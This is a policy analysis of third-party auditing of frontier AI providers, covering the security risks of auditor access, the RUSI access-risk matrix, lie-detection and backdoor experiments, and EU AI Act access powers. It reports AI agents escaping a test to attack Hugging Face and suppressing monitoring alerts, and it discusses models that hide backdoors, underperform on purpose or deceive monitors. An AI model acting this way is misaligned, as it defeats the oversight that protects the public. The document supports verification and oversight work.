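# Third-party verification of frontier AI compliance and the security risk of giving auditors access

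## Compliance claims, attestations and the argument against access

Third-party verification of AI compliance means that someone other than the provider of a frontier model checks whether the provider meets its safety and security obligations. These providers develop the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and place them on the market. Much of what the public knows about their conduct comes from attestations, which are a provider's own signed statements that it meets a requirement. A provider may attest that it protects its model weights (the numbers learned in training) against theft, and that it tested a model for dangerous capabilities before release. A regulator cannot tell from an attestation alone whether it is true, so it wants an auditor, an authorised outsider, to check. Providers object that each outsider they give access to is another person through whom the weights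 could leak.

On 29 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, sent its first binding requests for information. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and post-release monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission later named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, as dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. Both had already volunteered documents, which the Office judged insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Commission does not want to rely on providers' statements alone and is building its own secure test environments, according to a report by Germany's Heise relayed in etailment's *EU-Kommission*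 (2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, after OpenAI models had broken out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight of its tests while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. Bonta also claims that nobody outside OpenAI can know the extent of the violations because the company is not transparent, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These are allegations, but the last one describes the general difficulty of verifying compliance from outside a company.

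### Three things to verify

An outsider may want to check three things: the model's behaviour (what it can do and what it tends to do), the provider's information security (how well it guards weights, code and user data against theft and tampering), and whether the provider keeps to its own safety framework. The framework sets out which catastrophic risks the provider watches for and what it will do when a model becomes dangerous. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

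Good results on one of these give an outsider little evidence about the others. A provider can keep a well-behaved model on a poorly secured server, or have excellent security but skip the tests it committed to in its framework.

The provider holds the evidence for all three. Anyone can query a released model, but only the provider has the unreleased versions, the versions that run without safety filters, and the records of its own tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, or whether the provider softened or withheld bad results. It adds that a model can do harm without reaching a customer. Evidence about security is in access logs, network plans and incident files, which any sensible company keeps private. Evidence about the framework is in internal reports, records of decisions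 and the memories of staff. The agreements OpenAI announced with four outside assessors in November 2026 give a fair idea of what an outsider lacks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what the assessors might receive: model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and conversations with researchers and engineers.

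A provider that holds the evidence can also shape it, so verification, unlike attestation, requires evidence that the provider cannot freely shape. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a crude form of this problem, in which a developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive for catching the swap, and more queries or computing power could not make up for its absence.

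### Compliance reviews and evaluations

In what Homewood and colleagues call a third-party compliance review, an independent external party assesses whether a provider complies with its own safety framework. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews by the time the paper was published.

A compliance review checks whether a provider followed its own framework, while an evaluation tests the model. Suppose a framework promises a bioweapons test before every major release. An evaluator runs the test and measures how far the model would help an attacker. A compliance reviewer checks whether and when the provider ran the test, whether the responsible executive saw the result, and whether the promised safeguards followed. A provider can break every procedural promise it made and still produce a harmless model. A compliance review also won't expose a weak framework,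 because a provider can follow one to the letter. Homewood and colleagues use the term "adequacy review" for an examination of whether the framework is good enough for the risks.

The Frontier Model Forum, the providers' industry body, leaves regulatory compliance out of the scope of its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). The report treats outside assessments as a complement to internal safety processes, never a replacement for them. It separates confirmatory assessments, in which outsiders examine how the provider did its own tests and whether its conclusions hold, from robustness assessments, in which outsiders apply their own methods. Confirmatory work comes closer to a compliance review, but it checks whether a test was sound rather than whether the provider kept a promise.

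Compliance reviews matter to the dispute over access because most of their evidence comes from outside the model. Homewood and colleagues sort the possible sources into structural information (organisation charts, public policies), procedural information (internal reports, system documentation), operational information (staff interviews, outside inquiries) and technical information (codebases, monitoring systems). An auditor can learn a good deal from the first three kinds without access to the model's weights.

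The method works poorly on vague commitments, because an auditor can only check promises that are definite enough to break. OpenAI's first framework described its risk thresholds as "speculative", and Anthropic's said only that the company "may" consult outside experts. Homewood and colleagues fear that reviews of such clauses will become box-ticking. They want providers to write commitments that specify a trigger and a required response.

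### The argument against access

Providers give several reasons for limiting access. The security argument is the most serious of them, and it runs as follows:

1. To verify a provider's claims, an auditor needs access to non-public information.
2. Each added holder of access adds a route for attack.
3. The theft or misuse of a frontier model is grave, and nobody can undo it.
4. Access may therefore create the harm that it is meant to detect.

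Advocates of auditing concede much of this argument. Brundage and colleagues hold that meaningful assurance requires non-public technical and organisational information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that wider access can raise the risk of leaks, and adds that knowledge of a provider's security architecture is dangerous in itself. Homewood and colleagues cite 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In one case, by their account, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a cloud security compliance review and later used it to break into the storage of the bank Capital One. Theft of model weights is serious because a thief who copies the file can run the model without the provider's safeguards, and no court order will recover the copy.

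Still, each step of the argument against access has a good answer. Auditors do need non-public access, but how much they need depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues varied three resources (access to the model, number of queries, computing power) and measured how well a simulated auditor did. When the task was to estimate a classifier's bias between two groups, queries and computing power mattered more than access. When the task was to detect lies by language models, opening a single hidden layer to the auditor brought most of the benefit, and deeper access added little. An auditor can therefore sometimes accept less access in return for more data or computing power. The experiments used small classifiers and four language models well below the frontier, and none of them tested a security claim, so the specific trade-offs will not carry over, though the principle probably will. Goyal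 and colleagues also note that even ordinary customer access lets people extract training data, copy a model's abilities and defeat its safeguards, so a provider that sells such access has already accepted some exposure for money.

Each additional holder of access adds a route for attack, but some routes carry much more risk than others. The 247 incidents come to about a dozen a year, but without a count of third-party engagements, we can't calculate a rate of incidents per engagement. Brundage and colleagues observe that providers already share secrets with financial auditors, potential acquirers and penetration testers (people paid to attack a company's systems in order to find weaknesses). Homewood and colleagues list the usual precautions: logs of every file an auditor opens, access limited by role, supervised reading rooms, escorts, and vetting as strict as for new employees. Banks and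 cloud companies submit to private security reviews because reviewers find weaknesses, so a competent security audit could well reduce the overall chance of theft.

If the theft of model weights would be catastrophic, that is a reason to verify the provider's security as well as a reason to limit auditors' access. Weak security is also the failing that self-attestation is least likely to reveal. The provider may not know about it, because skilled intruders leave few traces and the staff who missed the vulnerability also draft the attestation. If the provider does know, disclosing the weakness would show attackers where to look and give claimants material for lawsuits. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A month later, the disclosure appeared in California's complaint, the Associated Press reported. Customers cannot detect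 weak security either, since they see how a model behaves but not how its servers are protected.

Experience in other industries supports the same conclusion. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, examines seven American security regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It identifies compliance verification as one of four foundations of a working regime, and finds more frequent security gaps where a foundation is weak. Of its four options for AI, it rates self-regulation lowest for the level of security achieved. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on case studies and interviews; nobody has measured how much security differs between the options for AI providers.

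Access may create the harm it is meant to detect, as the argument concludes, but refusing access may do the same if it leaves a security hole in place. Choosing between them requires some estimate of how likely and how bad each outcome is.

### Leaks and damaging tests

Giving auditors access can do harm in two ways, which call for different precautions. One is leakage through the auditor, which happens when a thief breaks into the auditor's systems, a dishonest employee sells what he has seen, or someone stores a file carelessly. Access to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos leaked in a similar way, though through a contractor rather than an auditor. The remedy is to limit what outsiders can hold and carry away.

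The other risk is damage done by the test itself. To learn whether a model can attack a computer network, someone has to let it try, often with its safeguards off. If the test environment has a gap, the model may attack a real network, as happened to Hugging Face. This can happen without a leak or an outside auditor; OpenAI was running that test itself. Holding an audit on the provider's premises reduces leakage but doesn't close gaps in the test environment. To prevent this kind of damage, the tester needs an isolated environment, live monitoring and the authority to stop the test. Such incidents are weak grounds for keeping auditors out, since a provider that tests alone runs the same risk.

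### Security and trade secrecy

Providers also refuse access to protect trade secrets, and they tend to cite this reason together with security. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, announced terms that let OpenAI withhold information for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Readers of the eventual findings will want to know which of the three reasons applied to any information withheld.

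Security-sensitive information and trade secrets differ in who is harmed by a leak. The public may suffer if a criminal obtains a plan of the provider's defences, whereas a competitor that learns the date of the next release gains at the provider's expense. Some material belongs to both categories, above all the model weights. So does the unwritten know-how of training, which Homewood and colleagues regard as a matter of national competitiveness. Confidentiality agreements, bans on working for rivals and the threat of damages do much to protect trade secrets, because courts can reach the companies that might receive them, but they do not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing from the auditor.

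Providers may also cite security to avoid embarrassment. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion piece in Financial Express, distinguishes protecting dangerous technical detail from protecting a company from embarrassment. It proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to leave out of a public report, and that the report record the reasons. The same approach would work for access, where a provider that objects on security grounds could have to convince an independent reviewer.

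### A rule for deciding

The comparison missing from the argument against access fits on one line. Access is justified when

q · d · H > Δp · L

where

- q is the chance that the provider is hiding, or has overlooked, a serious violation;
- d is the chance that the auditor finds it and the provider then fixes it;
- H is the harm that the fix averts;
- Δp is the added chance of a compromise because of the access;
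- L is the loss if that compromise happens.

With the invented values q = 0.1, d = 0.5 and Δp = 0.01, the left side is 0.05 × H and the right side is 0.01 × L, so access is worthwhile unless L is more than five times H. Suppose the auditor instead works in a supervised room on the provider's machines, and the inconvenience lowers d to 0.4 while Δp falls to 0.002. Access is then worthwhile unless L is more than twenty times H. Restrictions are worth having as long as they cut the risk by a larger factor than they cut the auditor's chance of success. Limiting the auditor to documents the provider chooses may fail this condition, because d can fall almost to zero.

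The rule is simpler when the audit covers security itself, because the harm averted is the same theft that the provider fears from the audit. Let r be the chance that the hidden weakness would otherwise lead to that theft, so that H = r · L. L then cancels from both sides, leaving q · d · r > Δp, so the severity of the theft is not by itself an argument against a security audit. With the first set of numbers, access is worthwhile if r is above 0.2.

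Nobody knows the true values, and the rule omits several things. It leaves out deterrence, although Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees perform better when they expect an audit. It also leaves out fees, staff time and the false confidence people gain when an auditor misses a problem and issues a clean report. If the audit includes a live test, the right side also needs the probability that the test causes damage multiplied by the size of that damage. L should count losses to society, so a provider that adds its own losses to competitors will make access look worse than it is.

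Risk also grows with the number of outside auditors. If five auditors each have an independent 2% chance of compromise (another invented figure), the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. The benefit grows more slowly if they all look for the same thing. If each has an independent 50% chance of finding and fixing a given violation, and q is still 0.1, the first auditor is worth admitting unless L exceeds 2.5 times H. By the fifth, the other four have probably caught the problem already. The fifth auditor adds about three percentage points to the chance of finding and fixing the violation and almost two to the chance of compromise, so is worth admitting only if L is less than about a sixth of H. Auditors with separate tasks, such as one for the model's behaviour and one for network security, avoid most of this decline because each can find what the others would miss.

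## What auditors need to see and what each kind of access exposes

The access a provider gives an auditor affects both the chance of finding a violation and the chance that the access leads to a theft. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) identify which kinds of access enable which kinds of attack. They consider this a first version, which others should revise as evidence comes in.

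The paper was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. RUSI's taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025 with evaluators, security specialists, policy experts and staff from frontier providers. The workshops and separate consultations involved 39 experts in total. Google, a provider with an interest in the findings, supported the project, though evaluators also had a say in the ratings.

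The report covers access by evaluation companies and independent researchers to closed models, whose weights the provider keeps private. It leaves out regulators and law enforcement. Hurel and colleagues assume that the provider grants access willingly, under a contract or a memorandum of understanding, and many of their proposed protections are contract clauses. A regulator that can demand access by law would need a substitute for those clauses.

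### Three levels of access

Hurel and colleagues use a scale from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* to describe how deeply an auditor can examine a model. Each of its three levels, AL1 to AL3, combines access to the model, information about it and time to work. The paper matches these levels to the three standards for "appropriate" access in the EU code of practice.

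AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. The auditor sends queries and reads the answers, but gets more access than a customer does. The provider supplies earlier checkpoints, the model's written reasoning, and a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse harmful requests. The auditor can also switch off the input and output filters. The provider also shares the model's standing instructions, a list of its safety measures, and an outline of which dangerous topics were in the training data. The work lasts at least 20 business days.

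AL2 adds grey-box access. The auditor can fine-tune the model (train it further) on any data, change how it picks its next word, and see the probability it assigned to each word in its output. The provider also describes its own test methods in detail.

AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The auditor sees the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works, and its gradients, which show how small internal changes would alter the result. The provider also hands over full reports of its internal tests and a detailed breakdown of the training data. When the paper came out in January 2026, its authors knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

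Hurel and colleagues include reading the weights in AL3. The original list of AL3 methods doesn't mention a copy of the weights, and the paper recommends giving auditors white-box tools through an interface that keeps the weights on the provider's servers. The risk of theft depends more on whether the weights leave those servers than on whether the access is called "white-box".

The main problem with limited access is false negatives, where the evaluator misses a dangerous capability. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes several ways this can happen. An evaluator who can test only the commercial product may mistake a refusal for an inability, because the safeguards hide what the model could do without them. Query limits can leave too few results for a reliable conclusion. Even with unlimited queries, evaluators can try only a tiny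 fraction of what users might type, so the result depends on their skill at drawing out capabilities. Black-box methods have proved particularly unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

A shortage of time has a similar effect. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with so little time mostly reuse existing tests and find the obvious problems. Limited information can also leave an evaluator dependent on the provider's word. For example, OpenAI gave METR, another evaluation organisation, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

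Deeper access exposes more information. Word probabilities can let an outsider work out a model's size and parts of its design. An auditor who fine-tunes a model learns which methods defeat its safeguards, and one who works for several providers may carry know-how from one to the next. Beyond the escorts and reading rooms familiar from other industries, the paper suggests accounts that expire automatically and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices. It also suggests that providers redact hazardous details that the findings don't depend on, and share the most sensitive reports, such as those on biological risks, only with evaluators that have strong security.

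The paper concludes that providers can reach AL2 today and that it is unlikely to pose significant security risks, but the RUSI ratings are less reassuring.

### Seven security risks

Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers of access into seven categories:

- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy of the model, by taking the weights or by distillation, which means training a new model on a large number of the original's answers.
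- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, for instance by poisoning its training data or planting a backdoor.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets round the safeguards with cleverly worded requests, or with instructions hidden in material the model reads. The model itself stays the same.
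- Accidental exposure: someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- Credential compromise: an attacker steals an auditor's login.
- Access persistence: an auditor's access stays open after the work ends, and someone exploits it.

They add weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the others. They consider only human attackers and human error, not misbehaviour by the model itself, so the ratings are little help with the risk that a model damages real systems during a test.

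Hurel and colleagues illustrate each category with a real incident, but few of the incidents involved an audit. For stolen credentials, they cite attackers who took login tokens from Salesloft's Drift chatbot in 2025 and used them to copy large volumes of data from companies that had connected the chatbot to their Salesforce accounts. This is good evidence that attackers can get in through a trusted third party, but it doesn't show how often they do so through evaluators. The closest parallel to a leak through an auditor is that of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023, after Meta had shared it with approved researchers.

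The authors call some of the threats hypothetical, meaning that the attacks look feasible given how current models work. They do not list which ones. They say public reporting of incidents is too limited to confidently separate theoretical risks from proven ones.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

The taskforce's main product is a table that rates how much each of eight kinds of access contributes to the seven risks and to weaponisation. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps meaningfully, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited. A dash below marks a combination the authors consider not applicable.

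| Kind of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers (AL1–2) | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals (AL2–3) | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals (AL2–3) | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
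| Configuration, such as standing instructions (AL1–2) | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data (AL2–3) | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results (AL1–2) | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and outside connections (AL1–2) | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure (AL2–3) | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

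The ratings describe how much each kind of access would help an attacker. They don't include the probability of an attack or the size of the loss, so the table can't be used to determine how much risk a particular auditor would add. That risk depends on who the auditor is and which protections are in place.

Hurel and colleagues draw four lessons. Every kind of access carries some risk, including plain queries, which an attacker can use for distillation or to scout for weaknesses. The ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind, because whoever has it can tamper with the model's behaviour directly. Stolen credentials and lingering access make the other threats worse, so managing logins and ending access on time matter in every audit. Finally, different data help different attackers. Training data can help someone rebuild the model, while evaluation results point to weaknesses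 in its safeguards.

The report also says that queries and evaluation data carry the lowest overall risk, which is hard to reconcile with its own table, where each has one "high" rating and configuration has none. The table also marks stolen credentials as not applicable to tools and connections, even though that kind of access includes login tokens and the report elsewhere links it to credential theft.

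Sixteen of the 47 ratings have cited sources, including only five of the 13 "high" ones. The eight "high" ratings without sources concern accidental exposure, stolen credentials, lingering access and the use of training data to reconstruct a model. All are plausible risks, and the first three are routine problems in computer security, but for audits of frontier models the ratings rest mainly on expert judgement.

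The matrix conflicts with the view that AL2 is fairly safe, because AL2 includes fine-tuning, which Hurel and colleagues class as changing the model's internals and rate "high" for four of the eight dangers. Much of the disagreement disappears once protections are taken into account. If an auditor fine-tunes an isolated copy that the provider deletes afterwards, the altered model never reaches customers. If the auditor can alter the copy that customers use, the "high" rating is justified. Giving auditors fine-tuning access is therefore reasonable only when the provider has built a secure environment for it.

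Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual controls. To prevent theft, they suggest environments that no file can leave, secure enclaves for work on the weights, logs of each session and a duty to destroy data afterwards. To prevent reconstruction, providers would review query patterns and forbid auditors to collect answers for distillation. Jailbreak testers would work in a limited time window and report their findings through an agreed channel. Hardware login keys, a check of the auditor's security beforehand and automatic expiry of access would guard against stolen credentials and lingering access. The provider is responsible for every technical control and shares responsibility for nearly all the others with the auditor.

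The list of controls has no entry for model manipulation, although its authors consider the ability to change a model the most dangerous kind of access. The closest control is isolated fine-tuning, which they list under jailbreaks.

### How much more an auditor finds with deeper access

Goyal and colleagues simulated each auditor with a probe, a small neural network that received whatever an auditor would see and produced a verdict. The probe's size represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination of access, queries and probe size 64 times.

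The fairness task used 1,650 small classifiers, programs that give yes-or-no predictions. The probe had to estimate a classifier's fairness gap:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

With a reasonably large probe, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. Sampling error explains most of this. If an auditor splits n queries evenly between the groups and compares the average yes-or-no answers, the standard error of the difference is at most 1/√n, which is 0.5 for 4 queries and 0.1 for 100. The outputs already contain the answer, so the auditor mainly needs more queries.

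The manipulation task, in which the developer swaps in the response to a different input, used 1,500 classifiers. The researchers scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the prediction stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. With access to every layer, the probe averaged roughly 0.7 across all the budgets, which is far from reliable detection. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

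For the lie-detection task, Goyal and colleagues used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe used a question and the model's reply to classify whether the reply was a lie, and its performance was scored on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 100 transcripts and that one layer, the probe scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, it scored 0.90, so thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer. With 3,000 transcripts and the one layer, it scored 0.98.

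The three tasks suggest when more queries can make up for shallower access. Goyal and colleagues drew a curve through all the combinations of access and queries that gave the same audit quality. If the curve runs from deep access with few queries to shallow access with many, the auditor can trade one for the other. This works when the outputs carry some trace of what the auditor is looking for, because more outputs make the trace clearer. A fairness gap is a property of the outputs, and a lie usually leaves some mark on the wording. But a bare prediction from the wrong input looks exactly like one from the right input, so collecting more predictions doesn't help.

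This also explains an apparent conflict with *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which says that different aspects of access do not appear to substitute for one another. Its example is a backdoor, which is very hard to find through queries even for an auditor who has the full training data. A backdoored model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger, so queries that miss the trigger don't reveal the backdoor. Auditors therefore have much more room to trade one kind of access for another when they are looking for something that shows up in ordinary outputs than when they suspect deliberate concealment.

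An earlier experiment on language models, which Goyal and colleagues cite, fits this pattern. In an "auditing game", a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model through an API did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show which made the difference.

More access can also mislead auditors. When Goyal and colleagues tested their probes on types of lies absent from the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one type, in which a model under pressure picks an answer it would not normally give, the probes scored slightly below 0.5 on two of the models, and access to hidden layers made detection worse, probably because the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. An auditor who can see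 inside a model still needs a method that works on forms of deception nobody has labelled yet.

These experiments were very different from a real audit. The models were small, and the auditors learned from labelled examples, which a real auditor may not have. The trade-off plots use whichever of the 64 runs scored best on the test data, and nobody could pick that run without already knowing the answers. Different methods might also do better with the same resources.

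Even so, the results point to a weakness in the RUSI matrix, which puts reading activations and reading weights in one row and rates the theft risk of both as "high". If one hidden layer gives an auditor most of the benefit, the provider can give access to that layer through an interface and keep the weights. Activations can help an attacker reverse-engineer a model, but sharing them is much safer than handing over the weights. Rating the two separately would make the matrix more useful in negotiations.

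### Assurance levels and the providers' position

Brundage and colleagues grade whole audits using four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. These levels don't correspond directly to AL1 to AL3, because they also cover records, staff interviews and computing hardware. The cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Length | Access | What the audit could miss | Estimated cost |
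|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box queries to several versions, with filters off if needed; some internal documents; the provider's attestations | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
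| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware attestation; tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Methods of evasion unknown even to well-funded experts | Several million dollars a year |

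In an AAL-1 audit, auditors test the model themselves, but much of what they report about the company is the provider's own account, which they have read but not verified. At AAL-2, auditors also rerun a sample of the provider's tests, compare written policy with practice, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them, and auditors drop that assumption only gradually at the two higher levels.

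In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier providers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. The level of assurance a regulator would need to rule out fraud was therefore not yet available.

The Frontier Model Forum, the providers' industry body, asks for much less. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) endorses outside assessments "where appropriate", as a complement to internal ones, and lets developers choose when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they look. It says assessors should show that they can protect sensitive material before they get any, and should receive only the minimum information necessary, with protection for training data and weights. For outsiders who apply their own methods, the Forum suggests that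 a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough. It says a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful", whereas AL1 includes one from the start.

The minimum-information rule is sound security practice, and Hurel and colleagues recommend much the same. The dispute is over who decides what information is necessary. If the provider decides, it also controls which problems the auditor can find. The Forum makes a fair point that its members know their own systems best and that good assessors were scarce in 2025. Those are reasons to consult the provider about scope, but they don't justify letting it make the final decision when the audit is meant to check whether it has kept its obligations.

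### Three claims and the access each requires

To test a provider's claim that its new model refuses requests for help with cyberattacks, an auditor needs at least black-box access to the version customers will get, with all safeguards on. Black-box queries can disprove the claim with one successful attack, but they can't prove it, however many requests the model refuses. If the model refuses all of 1,000 randomly chosen requests, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of requests of that kind. That bound doesn't cover the other kinds of requests a real attacker will look for.

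The matrix rates query access as high risk for jailbreaks, medium for theft, weaponisation, stolen credentials and lingering access, and low for reconstruction and accidental exposure. Once the model is on sale, most of that exposure exists anyway, because customers can send the same queries. The audit mainly adds a list of successful attacks, which the auditor has to guard until the provider has dealt with them.

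Suppose the provider claims that the model lacks a dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network. Refusals don't support this claim, because a capable model can also refuse. The auditor needs at least a helpful-only version with the filters off, which AL1 provides. If the model succeeds at the task, the claim is false, but a failure is inconclusive because the auditor may have prompted the model poorly or the model may have underperformed on purpose. When the release decision depends on the answer, the auditor should also be able to fine-tune the model, which requires AL2.

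The ratings for the first stage are again those for queries, though "medium" for weaponisation looks too low because the auditor has a model that will comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning adds the ratings from the row for changing internals, which are "high" for manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation and lingering access, and "medium" for theft, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. An isolated copy on the provider's servers, with access that expires on a fixed date, would address most of these risks.

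To check the last claim, that the weights are safe from theft, an auditor needs no access to the model, because studying the weights doesn't show who else can copy them. The auditor instead needs the list of people and programs with permission to read the weights, the access logs, the network plans and the incident records, along with interviews of the staff who run the systems. A penetration test would add direct evidence, and the testers could target a dummy file stored under the same protection as the weights. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, this work requires at least AAL-2, the first level at which they expect an audit to catch even basic failures of security controls.

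The RUSI matrix has no row for security records. The closest row is computing infrastructure, which has "high" ratings for stolen credentials and lingering access, "medium" for theft, manipulation, weaponisation and accidental exposure, and "low" for reconstruction and jailbreaks. Most of the danger comes from working logins, and an auditor can do much of the job without them by reading records on the provider's premises and watching an employee run commands. The auditor should choose the commands, because otherwise the employee would control what evidence the auditor sees.

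## The European Union's power to demand access to models

Under the EU's AI Act, a regulator can decide what an auditor needs to see and order the provider to show it. The European Commission gained this power over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Before then, the Commission relied on providers to grant access voluntarily. The American radio station KFGO reported that in May 2026 OpenAI had offered the Commission access, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage.

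### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission starts with Article 91 of the Act, which lets it require a provider to hand over documents and any other information needed to show that the provider meets its duties. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq. At this stage, the provider still holds the evidence and writes the answers. The threat of a fine discourages lying, but the Commission can impose one only if it discovers the lie.

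The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself on two grounds. The Office may assess whether the provider complies with the Act when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks across the EU, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Office therefore has to request information before it evaluates compliance, but after a serious incident it could evaluate the model without doing so. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

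The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can request access to the model through APIs (interfaces that let one program query another) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to comply. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards, but the provider has no right to one.

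Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies to any provider with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. According to Mondaq, the grounds for a fine include ignoring a request, answering it misleadingly and obstructing an evaluation. Under Article 93, the Office can also order a provider to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*.

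These powers are better suited to auditing a model's behaviour than to auditing the provider's security, which depends on records and staff interviews. Article 92 does not mention interviews or site visits. The powers Mondaq describes to interview people and inspect premises come from Article 75a, which covers certain AI systems, such as those a provider builds on its own model. To check how well a provider guards a model, the Commission would have to rely mainly on records demanded under Article 91 and technical access to the provider's infrastructure.

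### What an access decision can demand

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for such access. It is a binding law that sets out the procedure for Articles 92 and 101. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including the deadline. It may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how many queries it can handle). Such requirements prevent a provider from complying in name only, with an interface too slow for evaluators to finish their work.

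The access may include:

- APIs;
- "internal access", which the Regulation doesn't define;
- source code;
- model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model.

The Commission can also ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the wording allows it to ask for more. On paper, this exceeds AL3, the deepest of the three access levels. However, the access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation.

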